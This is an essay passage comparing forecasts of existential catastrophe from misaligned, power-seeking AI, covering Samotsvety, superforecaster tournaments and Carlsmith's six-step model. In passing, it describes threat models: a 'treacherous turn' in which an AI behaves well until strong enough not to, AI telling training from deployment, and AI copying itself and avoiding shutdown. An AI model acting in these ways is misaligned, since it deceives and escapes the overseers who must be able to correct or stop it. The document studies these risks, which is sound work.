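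The chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100%, so a perfectly consistent forecaster would get the same answer by estimating either one. Real forecasters don't, and their answers also depend on how many steps they divide the argument into. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, includes a separate precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. If a forecaster adds that as a seventh step, gives it 80% and leaves the other six unchanged, the total falls by a fifth even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

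### Sempere's route to 10%

Sempere argued mainly against people far more worried than Lifland. He thought a probability of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect", and he had recently met someone who gave 96% for 2070. He himself gave about a 40% chance of APS-AI becoming feasible by 2070 and about a 10% chance of doom.

He gave no deadline for his 10% estimate. If the deadline was also 2070, his estimate implies roughly a one in four chance of doom once the technology was feasible, compared with Lifland's 46%. Two differences would then contribute about equally to their disagreement. Lifland's probability that the technology would arrive by 2070 was 1.6 times as high, and his probability of doom if it did was 1.8 times as high.

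The 40% is surprisingly low compared with the update published the next day, in which the lowest of the eight forecasts for AGI by 2050 was 44%. This may be because Sempere was not one of the eight forecasters, or because the definitions differed. APS-AI has to beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, while AGI in the 2023 update only had to pass for a well-informed human. *AI Probability Trees* likewise describes Carlsmith's systems as much more advanced than the AGI in a Metaculus question.

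Sempere's first doubt about the danger was that he wasn't sure which of the old worries applied to real systems. The arguments that had impressed him most were about something like AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about the world and picks the best action, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. Neither is much like deep learning. He thought a near-term AI might have no desire to dominate the world and no ability to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

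Sempere distrusted long chains of reasoning built from such concepts, even when he could find no mistake in them. His example was the argument that a land value tax distorts nobody's decisions because no owner can change the value of a bare site. Many people have found this convincing, but in practice somebody has to measure the value of the land separately from everything on it, which can introduce inefficiency. He thought such problems would be severe in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead.

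Bensinger thought deep learning had increased the risk, because it produces opaque systems and gives developers few ways to control their inner workings. If current systems weren't scary, he thought, that was a reason to expect AGI later, but not to assume that nobody would ever build scary ones. Sempere asked what he was comparing deep learning with. Sempere thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was wildly safer than a self-improving AI of the older design would have been at the same level of ability. Bensinger answered that GPT-3 wasn't an AGI, so its safety was little evidence about the safety of an AGI built with deep learning.

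Much of the disagreement was about how suddenly the danger would appear. Sempere accepted that an arbitrarily capable AI would threaten humanity, but he doubted that the threat would arrive with the first system to meet some definition of AGI, and expected limited, less dangerous versions of it first. He thought AGI might be as transformative as the industrial revolution and people could still adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet. Bensinger expected "click" moments in which many abilities fall into place at once, and thought AI would quickly surpass human scientists, as it had surpassed human Go players. Another commenter objected that many people in AI safety dispute this kind of jump, and that without it Bensinger's argument doesn't easily support extreme probabilities.

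Lifland's 80% for disempowerment depends on the same issue, since it is based on the assumption that AI would pass quickly through the stage where it could do enormous damage but humanity would survive. Someone who expected that stage to last for years, with time to learn from the damage, might halve the 80%. Halving it would by itself lower Lifland's 35% to about 17%.

### How far to discount the people making the argument

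The objection Sempere found most powerful is that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AGI is dangerous, and no comparable community has done the same for the opposite case. Anyone comparing the two cases will therefore find the first better developed, whether or not it is right.

He quoted at length from a casual discussion among Samotsvety's members, whom he didn't name. In one passage, a member said that someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that the chance must be below one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident. The people who leave might include neuroscientists who think bigger networks won't be enough, engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect things to turn out safely by default. If pressed, they would probably give objections that sounded weak, but if they had to work on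 those objections for years, they might produce much more competitive arguments.

The discussion compared this with religion. Christianity has many more full-time apologists than full-time critics of their arguments, so the apologists have a ready answer to most objections and sincerely feel that they are winning. But defenders of evolution also had prepared answers to every creationist, and they were right. The argument therefore can't show that a view is false, and it would have counted against many scientific theories in their early days. It only makes winning debates weaker evidence that a view is true. The discussion suggested looking instead at whether people tend to move towards a view as they become better informed. Sempere mentions that other members made counterarguments but doesn't reproduce them.

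Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom the discussion placed at the sceptical end of the AI risk community, has described a related tendency in the existential risk community to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. When people first hear of a possible threat, it can be reasonable for them to give it something like a 10% chance of being existential. If that estimate is right, learning the truth would make them less worried nine times out of ten. People therefore usually become less worried about the threats they can study, but go on giving the obscure ones a 10% chance.

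Sempere also applied a discount for a more personal reason. At a rationality camp whose organisers took AI risk very seriously, he came to think that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more open to strange ideas, true or false. He said this lesson was personal and might not generalise. He also found it suspicious that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area so often raised people's estimates of the risk.

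Bensinger thought the selection argument was weaker than Sempere did. He said that people worried about AI look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the field was old enough for both sides to have found most of the important considerations. He added that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Sempere replied that MIRI was paying Bensinger to do research communications, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to disagree with him. Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to worry less. A commenter called Sphor thought one such post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written on the other side.

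In reply, Bensinger warned Sphor that if lopsided arguments prove bias and balanced ones prove that the writer isn't really worried, nobody can ever make a credible case for high risk. Sempere said he didn't need to suppose that anyone was being dishonest, since medieval theologians had produced many proofs of God without a conspiracy. He said experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but fuzzy arguments would move him much less. That is a workable answer, although in 2023 the case for expecting an AI takeover and the case against it both consisted mostly of fuzzy arguments.

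Sempere suggested that Samotsvety separate the probability a model gives from the probability that the model is roughly right, and then estimate the risk if it is wrong. Suppose Lifland's model gives 35% and the risk if it is wrong is 2%, a figure invented for this example. A forecaster would reach 10% overall by giving the model about a 24% chance of being roughly right, since 0.24 × 35% + 0.76 × 2% ≈ 10%. General unease about a community would have to be strong to lower an estimate from 35% to 10% without some disagreement about AI itself, though Sempere had both the unease and the disagreement.

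A reader who lowers Samotsvety's 25% because of worries like Sempere's could be correcting for them twice, since some of the forecasts behind it may already include a similar adjustment. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, commented that such worries were already part of why their own estimate was near 5%. They found the arguments for high risk persuasive but lowered their estimate because of where the arguments came from.

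Sempere didn't think the choice between his numbers and more alarming ones made much practical difference. His view made him a bit more concerned about other risks, including unknown ones, and more favourable to protections, such as bunkers, that would help in many kinds of disaster.

### Later estimates

Neither founder seems to have published a newer figure for the overall risk, but Lifland's later work gives no sign that he has become much more optimistic. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the one Lifland and his co-authors considered more likely, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In his AXRP interview, Lifland said the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but they had trouble making the geopolitics of a long slowdown plausible. In the good ending they published, a short slowdown is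 enough, though the characters can't be confident of that at the time. He added that members of the team would put different probabilities on such an outcome.

Sempere has also remained suspicious, writing on the social network Bluesky in November 2025 that some people want particular AI threat models to be right so badly that they distort the evidence to fit.

The group's October 2024 survey of possible disasters is the closest thing to a newer estimate. Members estimated the chance of AI causing a million deaths, which is a lower bar than a permanent takeover, and the deadline was much nearer. Their answers therefore can't replace the 2022 figures, but they still differed widely.

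## Why other forecasters gave lower numbers, and whom to trust

When Lifland posted the 2022 forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why Samotsvety put the risk at 25% when Metaculus put it at 2–2.5%. The reader wondered whether one group was known to forecast better, or whether forecasts of such risks were too unreliable to deserve much weight.

Lifland attributed the difference mostly to effort. He thought Metaculus rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on a great many questions, and guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also accepts forecasts from anyone with an account, while Samotsvety picks people with strong records. Another commenter mentioned a running joke that people who wrongly bet against the end of the world will never lose points for it.

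The point about selection is weaker than it looks. Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to people with better records, and Lifland himself noted that it had done only slightly better than the ordinary one. On yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecast scored 0.438 and the ordinary one 0.426, where higher is better. If selecting good forecasters could explain a tenfold gap, one might expect a bigger improvement. This doesn't weaken the point about effort, since reweighting doesn't help much if few of the forecasters have studied the subject.

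Samotsvety published Lifland's ranking of the AI risk forecasts he would give weight to, if he had to defer to someone:

1. individuals with great judgement who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith;
2. Samotsvety's aggregates;
3. an aggregate of superforecasters;
4. individual AI experts with great judgement who have not spent much time on such forecasts.

He was least sure where to rank the last group and could imagine moving it up to second. He gave little weight to anything else, including large surveys of AI researchers, whose answers varied widely with the wording of the question. Asked what would change his mind, he said that if researchers in such a survey put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 10%, he might lower his own forecast from 80% to 70%. If their answers were more coherent, an average of 25% might be enough for the same change.

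Following this ranking wouldn't necessarily lead to Samotsvety's numbers. Carlsmith is in the top tier, and by then he had put the risk by 2070 at just "more than 10%".

### Is Samotsvety better than superforecasters?

Lifland admitted he was biased about the third place in his ranking, but said he was pretty confident from experience. He pointed out that the three founders had finished among the top four forecasters on INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. He also gave two examples of superforecasters doing badly. Weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, they put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he put it at 55%. During the Delta wave of Covid-19, they gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would exceed 140,000, but the average peaked at about 150,000.

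A commenter who had forecast Covid closely remembered the Delta question as extremely easy, so they suspected it was unrepresentative. Anyone looking for a good group's mistakes will find some, so a fair test would compare the groups on questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would be excited to see such a tournament. A superforecaster added that superforecasters have little incentive to research every question deeply. This forecaster also said that Samotsvety lacked the larger platforms' diversity and more sophisticated aggregation methods, but thought effort mattered more.

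The INFER result is decent evidence that the founders are excellent forecasters, but not much evidence that the eleven people who forecast AI risk would beat a group of superforecasters who had studied the same material. Good Judgment later assembled such a group.

### Similar questions, different answers

The FTX Future Fund started the Good Judgment project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI came by then, compared with Samotsvety's 38%.

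The Future Fund's own numbers were really Beckstead's. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) put the same risk at 15% in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated threats to humanity between June and October 2022. A survey afterwards used the FTX definition of AGI, except for the clause that automatically counts human extinction. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 as 13%.

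| Forecasters | AGI by about 2043 | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe if AGI comes by 2070 | What counts as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 32% | – | 73% | 38% | Any existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline |
| Beckstead | 20% | – | 60% | 15% | Extinction or drastically reduced potential through loss of control, no deadline |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | 12% | 40% | 60% | 6% | As for Beckstead, but by 2200 |
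| XPT superforecasters | – | 13% | – | 3% | Human extinction by 2200 |
| XPT AI experts | – | 20% | – | 7% | Human extinction by 2200 |

Samotsvety's question was the broadest, because it included disasters in which AI does what its owners want. This difference can't explain most of the gap with Good Judgment, because even if a third of the 38% came from such disasters, about 25% would remain, four times the superforecasters' figure. The 2200 deadline probably matters little, since it leaves at least 130 years after AGI arrives. The XPT survey's narrower question matters more, because humanity could permanently lose control without dying out.

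The groups disagreed less about timing. Samotsvety published no forecast for 2070, but a straight line between its figures for 2042 and 2100 gives about 52%, compared with Good Judgment's 40%.

The difference in risk would have mattered to the Future Fund, which had offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its risk estimate from 15% down to 7% or up to 35%. Good Judgment's estimate was below 7% and Samotsvety's was above 35%, though Samotsvety's question was broader.

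The XPT's 13% is hard to interpret. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people answered it alone. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. If everyone had answered consistently, the chance by 2100 could not be lower. Lifland dismissed surveys of AI researchers for this kind of incoherence.

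In the main tournament, which had stronger incentives, the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the AI experts gave 12%. In a companion post on risk, Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of about 4% for a similar event.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Samotsvety's 25% for a takeover. An AI disaster that killed a billion people but left humanity in charge would count only in the XPT, and a takeover that left most people alive would count only for Samotsvety. Samotsvety's forecasters also had to assume that no earlier catastrophe would stop powerful AI from being built.

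Several of the XPT's arguments for low numbers were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Millions of people live in remote places, the logistics would be very hard, and humans would fight back. Those are better reasons to doubt extinction than to doubt a takeover. Other arguments apply to both, such as that governments would regulate AI and that nobody would trust it with critical systems.

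The superforecasters were concerned about AI despite their low forecasts. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the major risks, they gave AI the largest share.

### The disagreement comes after the first disaster

Good Judgment's superforecasters also estimated each of Carlsmith's six steps, so their disagreement with Lifland can be traced to particular steps. Their deadline was 2070 and Lifland's was 2100.

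| Step | Good Judgment, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 90% | 85% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 75% |
| *First three multiplied* | *42%* | *51%* |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| *Last three multiplied* | *0.5%* | *68%* |
| **All six multiplied** | **0.2%** | **35%** |

Lifland and the superforecasters nearly agree on the first three steps. Lifland gave only 65% for timelines when he used the 2070 deadline, so the superforecasters expected the technology sooner than he did. They also thought it more likely than not that alignment would be difficult. But the product of the superforecasters' answers to the last three steps is less than a hundredth of Lifland's.

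The biggest difference is over disempowerment. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, Lifland put the chance that it would go on to take over permanently at 80%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%. Lifland and Sempere disagreed over the same issue, which is whether people would have time to learn from early failures and recover.

Carlsmith saw the last step as substantially a matter of philosophy and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. But replacing the forecasters' 40% with Lifland's 95% would raise the product from 0.2% to only about 0.5%, so the values question explains little of the gap.

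When asked directly for the chance of the whole sequence, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, so the 0.2% is not their overall forecast. The two can differ because multiplying medians ignores how each person's answers are related. People who think disempowerment is likely may also think the earlier failures are likely, and their forecasts can raise the overall estimate without moving any single median much.

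The superforecasters' estimates also changed inconsistently. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone, and their direct estimates ranged from practically zero to 15%, with a median of 0.3%. One gave "20% or around 0%". They then discussed the questions, others joined, and everyone could update their estimates in May 2023. The median fell from 13.5% to 5% for disempowerment and from 76.5% to 40% for the final step, but the median for the whole sequence rose to 1%. This inconsistency is far too small to explain the gap with Lifland, but the difference between 0.2% and 1% probably means little.

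Carlsmith, who had originally estimated 5%, lowered his estimate only somewhat. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. He also thought good forecasters might outperform others most at weighing considerations that everyone already knows. If so, their unpersuasive write-ups are only a limited reason to ignore their forecasts.

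### Does short-run skill carry over?

Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year, and superforecasters earned their reputation in much the same way. Even Beckstead and colleagues, who chose superforecasters to judge their prize, said superforecasters had shown superior accuracy only on shorter-term events. Beckstead and colleagues thought of these judges as a lay jury of smart, impartial people.

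The XPT now offers a small test of whether short-run accuracy is informative about long-run forecasts. By 2025, organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to AI progress that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
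| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. These four results are less independent than they look, because one mistaken belief about language models could have caused the errors in all four forecasts. Still, people who were this surprised within three years probably also expected AGI too late. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%.

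Across all the scored questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot. That is a point in favour of aggregates like Samotsvety's, although combining only eleven people's forecasts cancels out less of their individual error.

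The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views on the long-term risks were all close to zero. So the scores are evidence against the XPT superforecasters' timelines, but they don't support Samotsvety's 25%. They are weaker evidence against Good Judgment's forecast, because that group gave Carlsmith's systems an 80% chance by 2070 and based its optimism on what would happen afterwards. Results on a mathematics benchmark are almost no evidence about whether humanity could recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster.

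The XPT also tried to reward good long-run forecasts without waiting for the outcomes, by giving people points for predicting what other forecasters would say ("reciprocal scoring"). The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This would favour the low numbers if people who are good at predicting their colleagues' opinions are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

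There is some reason to prefer Samotsvety to the XPT superforecasters on timelines. Neither Samotsvety nor Good Judgment has a record that should settle how large the risk is once AGI exists. Someone who trusted the two equally and ignored the differences in wording would get 22% by averaging their estimates of 38% and 6%, or about 17% by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

### Eight weeks of argument

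In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether a long discussion would bring the two sides closer, as it should if one side simply hadn't understood the other. They ran the test in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism had recommended.

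Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

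Each side could summarise the other's case well, and both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly and thought killing everyone would stay difficult. They gave a 30% chance of some severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. The concerned group's figure was not much higher, at 40%.

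Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views.

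A commenter thought the sceptics' failure to change their minds was strong evidence against the concerned group's case, because superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3%, whereas people working on AI safety who lowered theirs would have to accept that their work mattered less than they had believed. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to make a longer argument, which explains why the case is complicated but doesn't make it more reliable. The sceptics' response is some evidence against the case, but nine superforecasters chosen for their scepticism are a poor sample of open-minded judges.

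### The 2026 panel

Superforecasters' timelines have since moved closer to Samotsvety's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters on the institute's LEAP panel now give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2047. This implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2047, although LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

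Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median was 2% if AI was only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The second figure is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT.

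Most panellists did expect AI to cause serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Some panellists doubted that a far larger catastrophe would follow, and expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.
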